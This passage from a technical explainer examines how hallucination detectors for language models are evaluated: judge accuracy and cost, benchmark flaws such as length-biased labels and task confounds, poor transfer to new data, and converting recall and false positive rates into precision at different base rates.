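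Agreement with human labels is lower when the right answer is less clear. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash matched human labels on all 200 items of a synthetic test. It matched them on 85.8% of a set of 120 more natural items, some of which had ambiguous or time-sensitive answers.

Judges can also recognize invented software. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), which tests for hallucinations in code, a judge caught 93% of the hallucinations in 138 human-labelled responses, with 89% precision. The judge and the human labellers disagreed mostly on responses that used a real package but invented one of its functions. The researchers re-examined every disagreement after seeing the judge's verdict, which may have moved the human labels closer to the judge's.

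Summaries are harder to judge. *FaithBench* contains article summaries on which earlier detectors often disagreed, and in 2024 the detectors tested on it were right only about half the time. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) used a new prompting method called FaithJudge and got a balanced accuracy of 79.5% with GPT-4o and 84.0% with o3-mini, a small reasoning model. GPT-4o was already available in 2024, so some of the improvement probably came from the prompting. A majority vote of four judges, including o3-mini, got 80.2%, lower than o3-mini alone.

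Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested a current model, GPT-6 Sol. They compared it with five decision models, which choose between fixed verdicts and return a probability for each without writing any text. (One of the five was GPT-6 Luna, used in the same way.) These were the results for 2,675 answers from RAGTruth, with the price per million calculated from the study's total costs:

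| Judge | Recall | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy | Price per million answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 94% | 29% | 82.7% | $4,101 |
| pplx-decider | 69% | 3% | 82.7% | $34 |
| jev | 79% | 14% | 82.5% | $83 |
| d1 | 59% | 7% | 75.8% | $67 |
| clef | 40% | 3% | 68.2% | $408 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 98% | 70% | 64.0% | $164 |

The first three have nearly the same balanced accuracy but make very different errors. GPT-6 Sol misses few hallucinations but raises many false alarms, while pplx-decider does the opposite. Users can correct such an imbalance in most detectors by moving the threshold, but this is difficult with GPT-6 Sol because its reported confidence is nearly always high. Across all the study's tasks, it was at least 90% for 88% of all verdicts and for 69% of the wrong ones.

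Some of GPT-6 Sol's false alarms may be real errors that the annotators missed. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), human adjudicators reviewed two older sets of labelled summaries. When a GPT model and a Gemini model agreed with each other but not with the original label, the adjudicators sided with the models in 71% of cases on one set and 87% on the other. Liu, Xue and colleagues didn't have the RAGTruth labels reviewed this way, so the true false positive rate could be well below 29%.

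GPT-6 Sol did worse without a source. On FAVABench, a set of human-annotated ChatGPT and Llama answers, it missed 17% of the answers that contradicted known facts and flagged 48% of those without factual errors. On HADTest, where GPT-4o had inserted one error into each false answer, it missed 28% of the false answers and flagged 12% of the correct ones. The high agreement on short factual answers therefore doesn't hold for longer text.

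### The price of one million checks

Liu, Xue and colleagues used list prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Sol, and $0.02 per million input tokens for pplx-decider. The estimates below also make these assumptions:

- The question and documents take up 1,300 tokens, the answer 200 and the judge's instructions 150. The judge's verdict takes 80. These lengths reproduce the study's cost per answer on RAGTruth.
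- GPT-6 Sol does no hidden reasoning, and there are no discounts for bulk or repeated input.
- A rented GPU costs $3 an hour and is always busy. This is an assumed rate, not a list price.
- The search-based checker finds ten claims per answer. Splitting the answer takes 400 input and 200 output tokens, and each verdict takes 1,000 input and 50 output tokens. Each search costs one cent, which is also an assumed price.

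| Method | Work per answer | Price per million answers |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier on embeddings | 30 ms on a GPU | $25 |
| Perplexity, 3-billion-parameter model | 45 ms on a GPU | $38 |
| Small text-checking model | 25 to 165 ms on a GPU | $21 to $138 |
| pplx-decider | 1,650 tokens in | $33 |
| Semantic entropy, 3-billion-parameter model | 4.4 s on a GPU | $3,700 |
| GPT-6 Sol as judge | 1,650 tokens in, 80 out | $4,100 |
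| Five extra answers from GPT-6 Sol | 6,500 tokens in, 1,000 out | $23,000 |
| Search-based checking with GPT-6 Sol | 11 model calls and 10 searches | $128,000 |

The GPU times come from different studies and hardware, so small differences between those rows mean little. Grouping the five extra answers by meaning would add only about $60 to the $23,000. If the vendor charged for the shared input only once, the total would fall to about $12,600, still three times the price of the judge.

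Hidden reasoning tokens would widen the cost difference. At 1,000 per call, the judge would cost $14,100 and the five extra answers $73,000. Sampling is therefore hard to justify for an expensive closed model when a judge can do the same job. It is more reasonable with a small model on the user's own hardware.

Searches account for $100,000 of the $128,000 in the search-based estimate. Using pplx-decider for the ten verdicts would cut their cost from $25,000 to about $200 but leave the cost of searches unchanged. To save substantially, a developer would have to run searches for fewer claims or use their own document collection.

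### Where the extra cost pays off

The gap between cheap and expensive methods is largest when an answer is fluent, on topic and wrong in one detail. In Sinha's test, the GPT-4o-mini judge raised far fewer false alarms than embedding similarity at the same recall. Stronger models also have an advantage when answers involve calculations, as the earlier results on financial reports showed.

Small errors are a problem for decision models as well. On RAGTruth, pplx-decider caught 96% of answers with at least three marked errors but only 57% of those with one. It caught 42% of answers whose errors the annotators had marked only as subtle. GPT-6 Sol caught 91% of answers with a single error, but part of its lead comes from flagging more answers overall, since it also flags sound answers about nine times as often as pplx-decider.

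Expensive methods help much less when an answer is about the wrong subject, since embedding similarity separated swapped answers from sound ones almost perfectly. They may also help little when a small model has been trained on very similar material. LettuceDetect's published results on RAGTruth imply a balanced accuracy of about 84%, slightly above GPT-6 Sol's 82.7%, though GPT-6 Sol reached its score without any RAGTruth examples in its prompt.

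## How much of the reported accuracy comes from the test set?

A large part of the reported accuracy on several widely used test sets comes from flaws in the test sets themselves. Some contain prewritten answers whose wording reveals the label, and others get their labels from software that mistakenly marks long answers as wrong. When researchers removed these clues, one detector's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62 and another's from 0.85 to 0.58. Probes trained on labelled answers still beat guessing in some fairer tests, but they often fail on data unlike their training data.

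### Answers written in advance

Many test sets pair each question with a correct answer and a false one, both written before the test. *HaluEval* (2023) has 30,000 automatically generated false answers, 10,000 each for question answering, dialogue and summaries. It also has 5,000 hand-labelled ordinary ChatGPT replies, and 977 (19.5%) contained hallucinations. Detector studies mostly use the generated pairs, in which the false answers can differ from the correct ones in style as well as accuracy.

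*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) measured how well wording alone identifies false answers. It evaluated 22 detection methods on six datasets, mainly with Llama-3.3-70B, and included a control that uses no information from the model. The control represents each answer by its words, giving rare words more weight, and computes the cosine similarity between the false answer and the reference answer. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.71 on the medical set MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

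This control uses the answer key, which no real detector has. If the sound answer is the reference, it matches perfectly, and any answer worded differently scores lower, even if it is true. The 0.98 therefore doesn't prove that the probes relied on wording. Hussain and Kantarcioglu say that the prompts contained both answers, so a probe could in principle have made the same comparison. But that depends on how the tester sets up the prompt. The original HaluEval paper describes giving a model a question and only one answer to judge.

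A second experiment is more convincing. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe, DRIFT, is a logistic regression on the differences between activations at four upper layers. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval's prewritten answers but 0.62 when the model wrote its own. The model's own mistakes may be harder to detect than the ones written for the test, which could explain the drop. Either way, 0.62 is the more relevant figure for someone who wants to check a model's real output.

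Supervised probes did much better on HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe its answers as freely generated. DRIFT and the older SAPLMA probe both reached 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B and averaged 0.88 across twelve models. SelfCheckGPT averaged 0.56, although it needs ten extra answers per question.

These results need caution, because the paper gives conflicting figures for several of them:

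| Result | AUROC in one place | AUROC elsewhere in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Word-overlap control on HaluBench | about 0.50 | 0.77 |
| All methods on RAGTruth | 0.43 to 0.57 | 0.39 to 0.78 |
| DRIFT on HaluEval | 0.96 | 0.91 and 0.64 |
| DRIFT on MedHallu | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Classifier trained on deliberately corrupted answers, on HaluEval | 0.54 | 0.97 |

The first conflict matters most for the HaluBench result. The paper reports that the wording-only control scored 0.50, which would mean that DRIFT's 0.91 came from something other than wording. But it also reports that DRIFT beat the control by 0.144, which puts the control at about 0.77. HaluBench therefore probably contains wording clues as well. A DRIFT probe trained on HaluEval also scored higher on HaluBench (0.73) than on HaluEval itself (0.64) in the same experiment, which suggests that the two sets share some clue.

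The RAGTruth figures are just as hard to use, because the score of 0.78 contradicts the claim that no method beat guessing on RAGTruth. The score comes from a method that measures how much activations vary across ten sampled answers. With 500 test answers, guessing would usually score between about 0.45 and 0.55, so 0.78 is too high to be luck.

The low scores are also questionable, because RAGTruth's answers were written by older models, none of which are among the twelve in the study, and the human labels apply only to those answers. Either the probes read other models' text, or the labels didn't match the answers, which would make any detector look useless. Belikova and colleagues' meta-models scored well above guessing on RAGTruth's question-answering part, so *PARALLAX* isn't good evidence that activations carry no signal there.

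The size of the drop on HaluEval is also uncertain, because different tables give the starting value as 0.96, 0.91 or 0.64. The drop itself is easier to believe, because an unrelated team found a similar failure on a model's own answers (described below).

### Labels that punish long answers

If the model writes its own answers, researchers have to decide which ones are wrong. Many use ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that the answer and a short reference answer share in the same order. They divide the length of this sequence by the length of each text and combine the two results into an F1 score. Commonly, they label any answer scoring below 0.3 as hallucinated.

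*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives the example of a model asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, with "1813" as the reference answer. The model answers, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." One of its twelve words matches, so precision is 1/12, recall is 1, and F1 is 2/13, or 0.15. The rule labels the answer a hallucination. When the reference is a single word, a correct answer passes only if it has five words or fewer. The wrong answer "23 episodes" passes because it scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes".

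To measure how much this distorts the results, the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answer questions from NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA. They then labelled every answer twice, with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, and with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. On NQ-Open, ROUGE-L labelled 7.8% of Mistral's answers correct, while GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.0% correct. ROUGE-L therefore rejected at least four out of five answers that GPT-4o-mini labelled correct.

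Perplexity's AUROC on those Mistral answers fell 31%, from 0.852 with word-overlap labels to 0.584 with the judge's labels. The paper reports a drop of 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower score. Random guessing scores 0.5, so perplexity lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

The averages over all three question sets were:

| Detector | Llama, word-overlap labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, word-overlap labels | Mistral, judge labels |
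|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Length of the answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

The last row is a baseline that only measures the length of the answer. With word-overlap labels, it beat every real detector in the study on both models, as would be expected if the labels themselves largely depend on length. With the judge's labels, it still did better than guessing, because wrong answers tended to be longer, and it beat perplexity on Mistral. A detector isn't worth running if it can't beat answer length on the same answers.

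Some elaborate detectors may mostly be measuring answer length. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers also raised the AUROC on NQ-Open with word-overlap labels, from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions, although the answers still contained the same facts.

Semantic entropy held up better than the other methods and beat perplexity on both models under the judge's labels. OpenHalDet ranked the two the other way round, and the labels can't easily explain the difference, because OpenHalDet also used GPT-4o-mini. The prompt seems to matter, because when the researchers added five example questions with very short answers, perplexity scored 0.784 on Llama under the judge's labels and semantic entropy 0.773. On Mistral, semantic entropy stayed ahead, with 0.732 against 0.635.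 Testing both methods on answers in the format that users will see would help in choosing between them.

The judge also labels refusals as hallucinations. With the five examples in the prompt, Llama declined to answer 924 of the 4,150 SQuAD questions. A detector could score higher by recognizing "I don't have enough information", which is easy and not very useful.

### Errors in the better labels

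To check the judge, the researchers had three people label 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions. Agreement between the annotators was 0.80 on Cohen's kappa. The published figures fit a sample with 70 hallucinated answers and 130 sound ones:

| Labelling method | Hallucinations found, of 70 | Sound answers wrongly labelled hallucinated, of 130 | Kappa with the human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
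| GPT-4o-mini as a judge | 67 | 24 | 0.72 |
| Word overlap | 67 | 100 | 0.14 |

The judge is clearly better, but it still mislabelled 27 of the 200 answers. That is probably more than it would get wrong on a typical sample, because the researchers deliberately picked answers on which the two methods disagreed. (An appendix implies that they disagreed on all 200. They can't have, since each method found 67 of the same 70 hallucinations.)

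People make mistakes as well. Chen and colleagues trained annotators to label sentences as supported or unsupported by a source. Individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and when two agreed, they were right 89% of the time.

If the errors are random, they make detectors look worse than they are. Let a be the share of answers labelled hallucinated that are really sound, and b the share labelled sound that are really hallucinated. Then:

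measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

If 11% of the labels in each group are wrong, a perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of 0.89, and a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would measure 0.73. This calculation doesn't hold when the errors follow a pattern that the detector can also pick up. For example, word-overlap labels are wrong mostly about long answers, so they raise the scores of detectors that respond to length.

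RAGTruth's human labels are incomplete. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compared them with a refined set of labels and found differences in 1,546 cases. In 676 of these, the original annotators had marked no hallucinations. The refined labels marked 3,540 additional passages as hallucinations, of which 39% were generalizations that the source doesn't support and 25% were errors in numbers or logic. Flagging one of these passages would have counted as a false alarm under the original labels.

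Replacing the annotators with a model can cause the opposite problem. *LEMON* (2026) used Qwen2.5-32B to label new answers to RAGTruth's prompts, then checked samples of ten answers by hand. The model rarely missed a clear hallucination, but it often flagged text that was fine, especially in answers that read like lists.

### Recognizing the task or the author

A detector can also score well by identifying the type of answer, without checking any facts. Suppose a test set has 100 restaurant descriptions, 90 of them hallucinated, and 100 news summaries, 10 of them hallucinated. A rule that flags every description and no summary has a recall of 90%, a false positive rate of 10% and an AUROC of 0.90.

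In September 2025, *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* showed that RAGTruth has this problem. The researchers examined ReDeEP, which combines how strongly a model attends to its source with how much the model's stored knowledge changes its activations. For answers from Llama-2-7B, the results were:

| Task | Share of answers hallucinated | ReDeEP's AUROC |
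|---|---|---|
| Descriptions from data | 86% | 0.40 |
| Question answering | 52% | 0.64 |
| News summaries | 46% | 0.58 |
| All tasks together | not given | 0.73 |

ReDeEP's overall score was higher than its score on any single task, and on descriptions it did worse than guessing. The researchers also tested a rule that flags every description and nothing else, which reached an AUROC of 0.712. Neither SAPLMA (0.704) nor a semantic entropy probe (0.714) did noticeably better.

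The task is easy to recognize from the activations. The prompts for descriptions contain JSON data, and a logistic regression on Llama's last layer identified those prompts perfectly. Within each task, simple probes found some signal, but their AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.69 were far below the overall figures.

The problem comes from combining the tasks. The RAGTruth paper reports results for each task separately, as do Kovács and Recski for LettuceDetect. Even within a single task, though, knowing which model wrote an answer helps predict whether it is hallucinated. According to *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the share of hallucinated answers in the question-answering part ranges from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B, so a detector could do well just by recognizing GPT-4's style.

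The published hallucination rates for five of RAGTruth's six answering models show that a detector could score well on question answering using only the name of the model that wrote each answer. If each of the five wrote the same number of answers, such a detector would have an AUROC of about 0.76, almost as high as the 0.77 that Belikova and colleagues' best meta-models reached on the same task. Their detectors may have learned something more useful, but only separate results for each answering model could show that.

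### Detectors on unfamiliar data

The September 2025 study also trained or tuned five detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on answers to SQuAD questions. All five scored close to chance, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.55. ReDeEP has no trained classifier, but its settings still have to suit the data. On Dolly, another set of answers based on documents, it scored 0.62 with settings chosen on Dolly and 0.50 with settings chosen on RAGTruth.

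The failure may be somewhat less complete than it looks, for two reasons. First, the detectors were trained on one definition of hallucination and tested on another. The SQuAD labels came from a Llama model that compared each answer with a reference, while RAGTruth's annotators looked for claims that the source didn't support. Second, the simple probes' reported AUROC mostly equals their reported average recall, which happens when researchers compute AUROC from yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores. In that case, a probe with a useful signal could score poorly because its threshold was badly placed. This threshold problem doesn't apply to ReDeEP, which still scored only 0.52.

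Obeso and colleagues' probes, by contrast, did carry over to medical answers and mathematics. They were trained on far more varied data and to detect a narrower kind of error. The September 2025 paper itself recommends that detectors concentrate on specific, clearly defined kinds of hallucination. Some probes therefore do carry over to new data, but a developer shouldn't assume that a particular one will.

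Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, offer a possible explanation for the failures. They gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters prewritten sound and hallucinated answers from TruthfulQA, HaluEval's dialogues and another dialogue set, FaithDial. Then they built a very simple detector:

1. Average the activations for the sound answers, and separately for the hallucinated ones.
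2. Subtract the first average from the second. The result is a single direction in activation space.
3. Score a new answer by how far its activation lies along that direction.

This one direction had an average AUROC of 0.834. A logistic regression that used the whole activation reached 0.952, and none of twelve more elaborate designs did better. When the researchers removed the direction from the activations, the AUROC of a logistic regression with no penalty on large weights fell from 0.928 to 0.499.

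That collapse is almost entirely a mathematical consequence of removing the direction, which gives both groups the same average activation. A logistic regression fitted to two groups with the same average can do no better than give every answer the same score. The 0.834 is better evidence that one direction carries most of the signal.

The direction also depends heavily on the dataset. Directions from different datasets had an average cosine of about 0.12, so they were almost at right angles. A probe fitted to one dataset would therefore measure something nearly irrelevant to the next. Lee and colleagues think that different types of hallucination have different directions, but quirks of style in each dataset could produce the same result. They did rule out length as the main clue, since length alone scored only 0.51 to 0.61 on their three datasets.

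In a small pilot, they also tested the direction on the model's own answers. A probe for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.943 on TruthfulQA's prewritten answers. When they applied the direction from those answers to 817 of Qwen's own answers, the AUROC was 0.477, slightly worse than guessing. This result supports *PARALLAX*. The pilot didn't report a score for a probe trained on the model's own answers, so it doesn't show that a model's own errors are undetectable. HALT, which did train on models' own answers, detected their errors well.

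### A checklist for reading a detector paper

1. Did the tested model write the answers itself, without instructions to make mistakes? If not, expect a lower score in real use.
2. Who labelled the answers? Word-overlap labels are a reason to set the results aside, at least when answers are longer than a few words. With an LLM judge, look for a human check on a random sample, and find out how the judge treated refusals.
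3. How well does answer length do on its own? The test takes a few lines of code, so there is little excuse for leaving it out.
4. Are there separate results for each task and each answering model? An overall score that is higher than all the separate ones is a warning sign.
5. Did the detector train on the test data? Lynx, a detector from the company Patronus AI, learned from CovidQA, PubMedQA, DROP and FinanceBench examples. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025) therefore left out its results on all four sets.
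6. Did the researchers train on one dataset and test on another, with the threshold and other settings fixed beforehand?
7. How many test answers were there? With 50 hallucinated and 50 sound answers, guessing can easily produce an AUROC anywhere from 0.39 to 0.61.
8. Does the detector cope with small changes in wording? The September 2025 paper cites work in which negating the test sentences was enough to reduce SAPLMA's accuracy to guessing.
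9. Do the figures in the abstract, text and tables agree? If they don't, wait for a correction or a replication before relying on them.

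## What does an accuracy figure mean where hallucinations are rare or common?

In the WikiBio test, Sinha's detector classified 91.6% of the texts correctly, which looks like a strong result. But 92% of the texts contained hallucinations, so a program that flagged every text without reading it would have scored 92%. The detector flagged half of the sound texts by mistake, and Sinha acknowledges that the accuracy is misleading. (It also doesn't quite fit the other figures. At a base rate of 92%, the published recall and false positive rate give an accuracy of 92.8%, which is still hardly better than flagging everything.)

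Recall and the false positive rate are more informative than accuracy because they don't depend on how common hallucinations are. Recall is the share of hallucinated answers that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of correct answers that it flags. Combined with the base rate, they show how likely a flagged or unflagged answer is to be hallucinated.

### From recall to precision

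Let r be the recall, f the false positive rate and p the base rate. Hallucinations make up a share p of all answers and the detector flags r of them, so flagged hallucinations are a share rp of the total. Sound answers make up 1 − p and the detector flags f of them, which adds f(1 − p). Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

The same reasoning gives the error rate among cleared answers, meaning those the detector doesn't flag:

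error rate among cleared answers = (1 − r)p / ((1 − r)p + (1 − f)(1 − p))

Both formulas are cases of Bayes' rule. For a detector with 80% recall and a 20% false positive rate, 1,000 answers would divide as follows:

| Base rate | Hallucinations flagged | Sound answers flagged | Precision | Share of cleared answers that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 80% | 80% |
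| 10% | 80 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 31% | 97.3% |
| 2% | 16 of 20 | 196 of 980 | 7.5% | 99.5% |

The detector's accuracy is 80% in every row. A program that never flagged anything would score 50%, 90% and 98%.

When 10% of answers are hallucinated, more than two thirds of the detector's flags are false alarms, but 97.3% of the answers it clears are sound, compared with 90% of all answers. When 50% are hallucinated, most flags are correct, but one in five cleared answers is hallucinated, so a clean result isn't very reassuring.

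This is easy to calculate by hand using odds. A base rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. A flag multiplies the odds by r/f, here 4, which gives 4 to 9, or 31%. Clearing an answer multiplies them by (1 − r)/(1 − f), here 1/4, which gives 1 to 36, or 2.7%.

The odds also show that lowering the false positive rate can improve precision more than raising recall can. For flags to be right more often than wrong at a base rate of 2%, r/f has to be above 49. With 80% recall, that requires a false positive rate below 1.6%. Raising recall to 100% while leaving the false positive rate at 20% would only increase precision from 7.5% to 9.3%.

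Balanced accuracy doesn't change with the base rate, but two detectors with the same balanced accuracy can differ in how often they are right when they flag or clear an answer. GPT-6 Sol and pplx-decider both had a balanced accuracy of 82.7% on RAGTruth. If 10% of answers were hallucinated and the detectors' error rates stayed the same, 26% of GPT-6 Sol's flags would be right, compared with 72% of pplx-decider's. If 60% were hallucinated, most flags from either would be right, but 32% of the answers pplx-decider cleared would be hallucinated, compared with 11% for GPT-6 Sol.

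F1 changes with the base rate. The detector in the table is the same in every row, but its F1 is 80% in the first, 44% in the second and 14% in the third. Comparing F1 scores from test sets with different base rates is therefore rarely useful.

### How often do models hallucinate?

Published hallucination rates range from about 1% to well over half. Some of the highest come from *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), which uses 950 opening questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding. In each conversation, a second model asked two follow-up questions. Outside coding, the model under test had to cite a source for its factual claims, and a judge looked up and read the sources. A claim counted as hallucinated if its source didn't exist or didn't support it. In one example, a model claimed that the SimpleQA question set covers time-sensitive knowledge and cited a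 real paper about SimpleQA, but that paper requires answers that don't change over time.

Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it. GPT-5.2 with reasoning had an average rate of 53.8% without search and 38.2% with it. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

A developer can't simply copy these averages as base rates. The coding figure is the share of *responses* with an error, while the other three are shares of *claims*. Search cut Claude's hallucination rate on research questions from 84.0% to 29.6%, but its hallucination rate in coding was slightly higher with search (29.0%) than without (25.7%). In later turns of a conversation, the rate rose on the tasks with citations, partly because models repeated their own wrong references, but fell in coding.

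The judge makes mistakes too. It agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of verdicts about whether a source supported a claim. With search, it found unsupported content in 29.5% of Claude's claims on research questions. If all its mistakes went in the same direction, the true figure could be as low as about 17% or as high as about 42%.

The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* contrasts these results with a claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that language models no longer hallucinate. His claim is nearly true for easy material. Fan and colleagues cite a hallucination rate of around 1% for the GPT-5 family on LongFact, whose topics are well documented on the web.

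Other tests fall in between:

- *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists rates for answers based on supplied sources, from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B. The models on the list date from 2024 and 2025. Vectara, which runs the leaderboard, has also introduced a new set of articles for its summarization leaderboard, meant to challenge even models like GPT-5, so rates from the old and new sets aren't comparable.
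- *HalluWorld* (2026) compares models' statements with an artificial world in which the truth is known. On the 12 hardest settings of its grid tests, GPT-5.5 averaged 17.1%, but its rate in a single setting ranged from 0% to 37.5%.
- OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra a rate of 4.2% on an internal test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI had changed this figure to 2% on launch day and later changed it back. Two Stanford researchers told her that the model's system card doesn't even give the number of test items.

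The next table shows how the detector with 80% recall and a 20% false positive rate would perform at these base rates. It assumes that recall and the false positive rate stay the same in every setting, which is optimistic.

| Test and model | Hallucination rate | Precision | Hallucinations among cleared items |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, GPT-5 family | about 1% | 4% | 0.3% |
| OpenAI's internal test, GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 15% | 1.1% |
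| FaithJudge leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.3% | 21% | 1.6% |
| HalluWorld's hardest grid settings, GPT-5.5 | 17.1% | 45% | 4.9% |
| HalluHard with search, Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.2% | 63% | 9.8% |
| HalluHard without search, Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 86% | 27% |

If Astra's hallucination rate were 2% instead of 4.2%, precision would fall by half, to 7.5%, and the number of false alarms per real hallucination would double.

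Some published "hallucination rates" aren't base rates, and it would be a serious mistake to put them into Bayes' rule. AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 expert-level questions, leaves out correct answers and divides the wrong answers by the sum of wrong answers, partly wrong answers and refusals. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* gives GPT-5.5's rate on this measure as 86%. This is how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 34 wrong and declines to answer six. Its rate on this measure is 34/40, or 85%, but only 34 of its 94 answers (36%) are wrong.

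The safest way to estimate the base rate is to label a random sample of the answers the detector will check. If 20 of 200 answers are hallucinated, the true rate is probably between 7% and 15%. If only 4 are, it's probably between 0.8% and 5%, and the precision of the detector above could be anywhere from 3% to 17%.

### What an AUROC means at a chosen threshold

Many detector papers report only an AUROC, which can't go into Bayes' rule. An approximate conversion is possible if the scores of sound answers follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) and those of hallucinated answers follow another of the same width, d standard deviations higher. Then:

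AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

false positive rate = Φ(z − d)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, and z is the value for which Φ(z) equals the recall, so z is 1.645 for 95% recall. An AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to d = 1.812, which makes the false positive rate at that recall Φ(−0.167), or 43%.

| AUROC | False positive rate at 80% recall | False positive rate at 95% recall | Precision at 95% recall and a 10% base rate |
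|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 46% | 76% | 12% |
| 0.80 | 36% | 68% | 14% |
| 0.90 | 17% | 43% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 7% | 25% | 30% |
| 0.99 | 0.7% | 5% | 68% |

A detector with an AUROC of 0.75 that catches 95% of hallucinations also flags about three quarters of the sound answers. If 10% of all answers are hallucinated, its precision is 12%, only slightly better than picking answers at random.

The results of Obeso and colleagues allow a rough check of the bell-curve assumption. On Llama-3.3-70B's LongFact answers, perplexity, the linear probe and the LoRA probe had AUROCs of 0.71, 0.87 and 0.90. For a false positive rate of 10%, the formula predicts recalls of 31%, 62% and 70%, and the measured recalls were 30%, 65% and 72%. The formula was less accurate for semantic entropy, which also had an AUROC of 0.71 but a recall of 39% rather than the predicted 31%.

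It can also fail badly. A detector might give 80% of hallucinations a higher score than any sound answer and score the other 20% no differently from sound ones. An embedding detector might come close to this if most errors were answers about the wrong subject and the rest were wrong dates. A detector with exactly this pattern would have an AUROC of 0.90 and raise no false alarms at 80% recall. To reach 95% recall, it would have to flag 75% of sound answers, not the 43% in the table.

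Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee (2025), in *Beyond Easy Wins*, object that AUROC gives equal weight to every false positive rate, including those too high for practical use. They study detectors of AI-written text, where a false flag can mean accusing an honest student of cheating. They propose averaging recall over all false positive rates, with the weight halved for every five-point increase in the rate. This makes sense for accusations but suits a first-stage filter less well, because a filter that has to catch 95% of hallucinations may operate at high false positive rates, which count for almost nothing in this average. Reporting recall at two or three stated false positive rates would serve both kinds of user.

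### Answers with many claims

Long answers make false alarms more likely. Suppose a detector checks each claim separately and wrongly flags 5% of sound claims. If its mistakes are independent, it flags at least one claim in 64% of completely sound answers with 20 claims (1 − 0.95²⁰). With 12 claims, about the average in a sample of ten HalluHard answers, the figure is 46%. To flag only 5% of completely sound 20-claim answers, the detector could wrongly flag only 0.26% of sound claims.

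Hallucinations add up in the same way. If 1% of claims are false, and again independent, 18% of 20-claim answers contain at least one. Suppose the detector also has 80% recall for single claims. This is how it performs at each level:

| | Single claims | Whole answers with 20 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1% | 18% |
| Recall | 80% | 93% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 64% |
| Precision | 14% | 24% |

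Recall is high for whole answers mainly because the detector has 20 chances to flag something in each one, rightly or wrongly. A flagged answer has a 24% chance of containing a hallucination, only slightly above the 18% for all answers. A flagged claim has a 14% chance of being false, which is 14 times the base rate, and the reader knows which claim to check.

In practice the mistakes probably aren't independent. A detector that has trouble with one style of writing may raise many false alarms in a few answers and none in the rest. The share of sound answers it flags would then be between 5% and 64%.

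When hallucinations are common, labels for whole answers can become useless. Claude Opus 4.5 with search had a hallucination rate of 29.6% per claim on HalluHard's research questions. If errors were independent, about 99% of its 12-claim answers would contain at least one hallucination, so a detector that flagged every answer would be almost perfectly accurate.

### Calibrated scores

A detector's scores can be read as probabilities only if they are calibrated. To check this, a developer groups labelled answers by score and compares the average score in each group with the share of its answers that are hallucinated. If the two differ, a common correction is Platt scaling, which fits a logistic regression to turn raw scores into probabilities.

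Calibration doesn't improve a detector's ability to rank answers. If 10% of answers were hallucinations, a detector that gave every answer a score of 0.10 would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

A calibrated score is also tied to the base rate of the answers used to calibrate it. HALT-RAG's developers calibrated it on HaluEval, where half of the examples are hallucinated. A score of 0.80 there means odds of 4 to 1. To use the score at another base rate, multiply its odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old:

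new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

At a base rate of 10%, this gives odds of 4 × (1/9) / 1 = 4/9, so the score of 0.80 should be read as 0.31. Someone who uses the uncorrected scores to decide which answers to trust would greatly overestimate the risk of hallucination.

### Choosing a threshold for a target recall

Conformal calibration, the method that Sinha used, sets a threshold for a target recall without assuming anything about the shape of the score distribution. Suppose the target is 95% and a developer has 99 answers known to be hallucinated:

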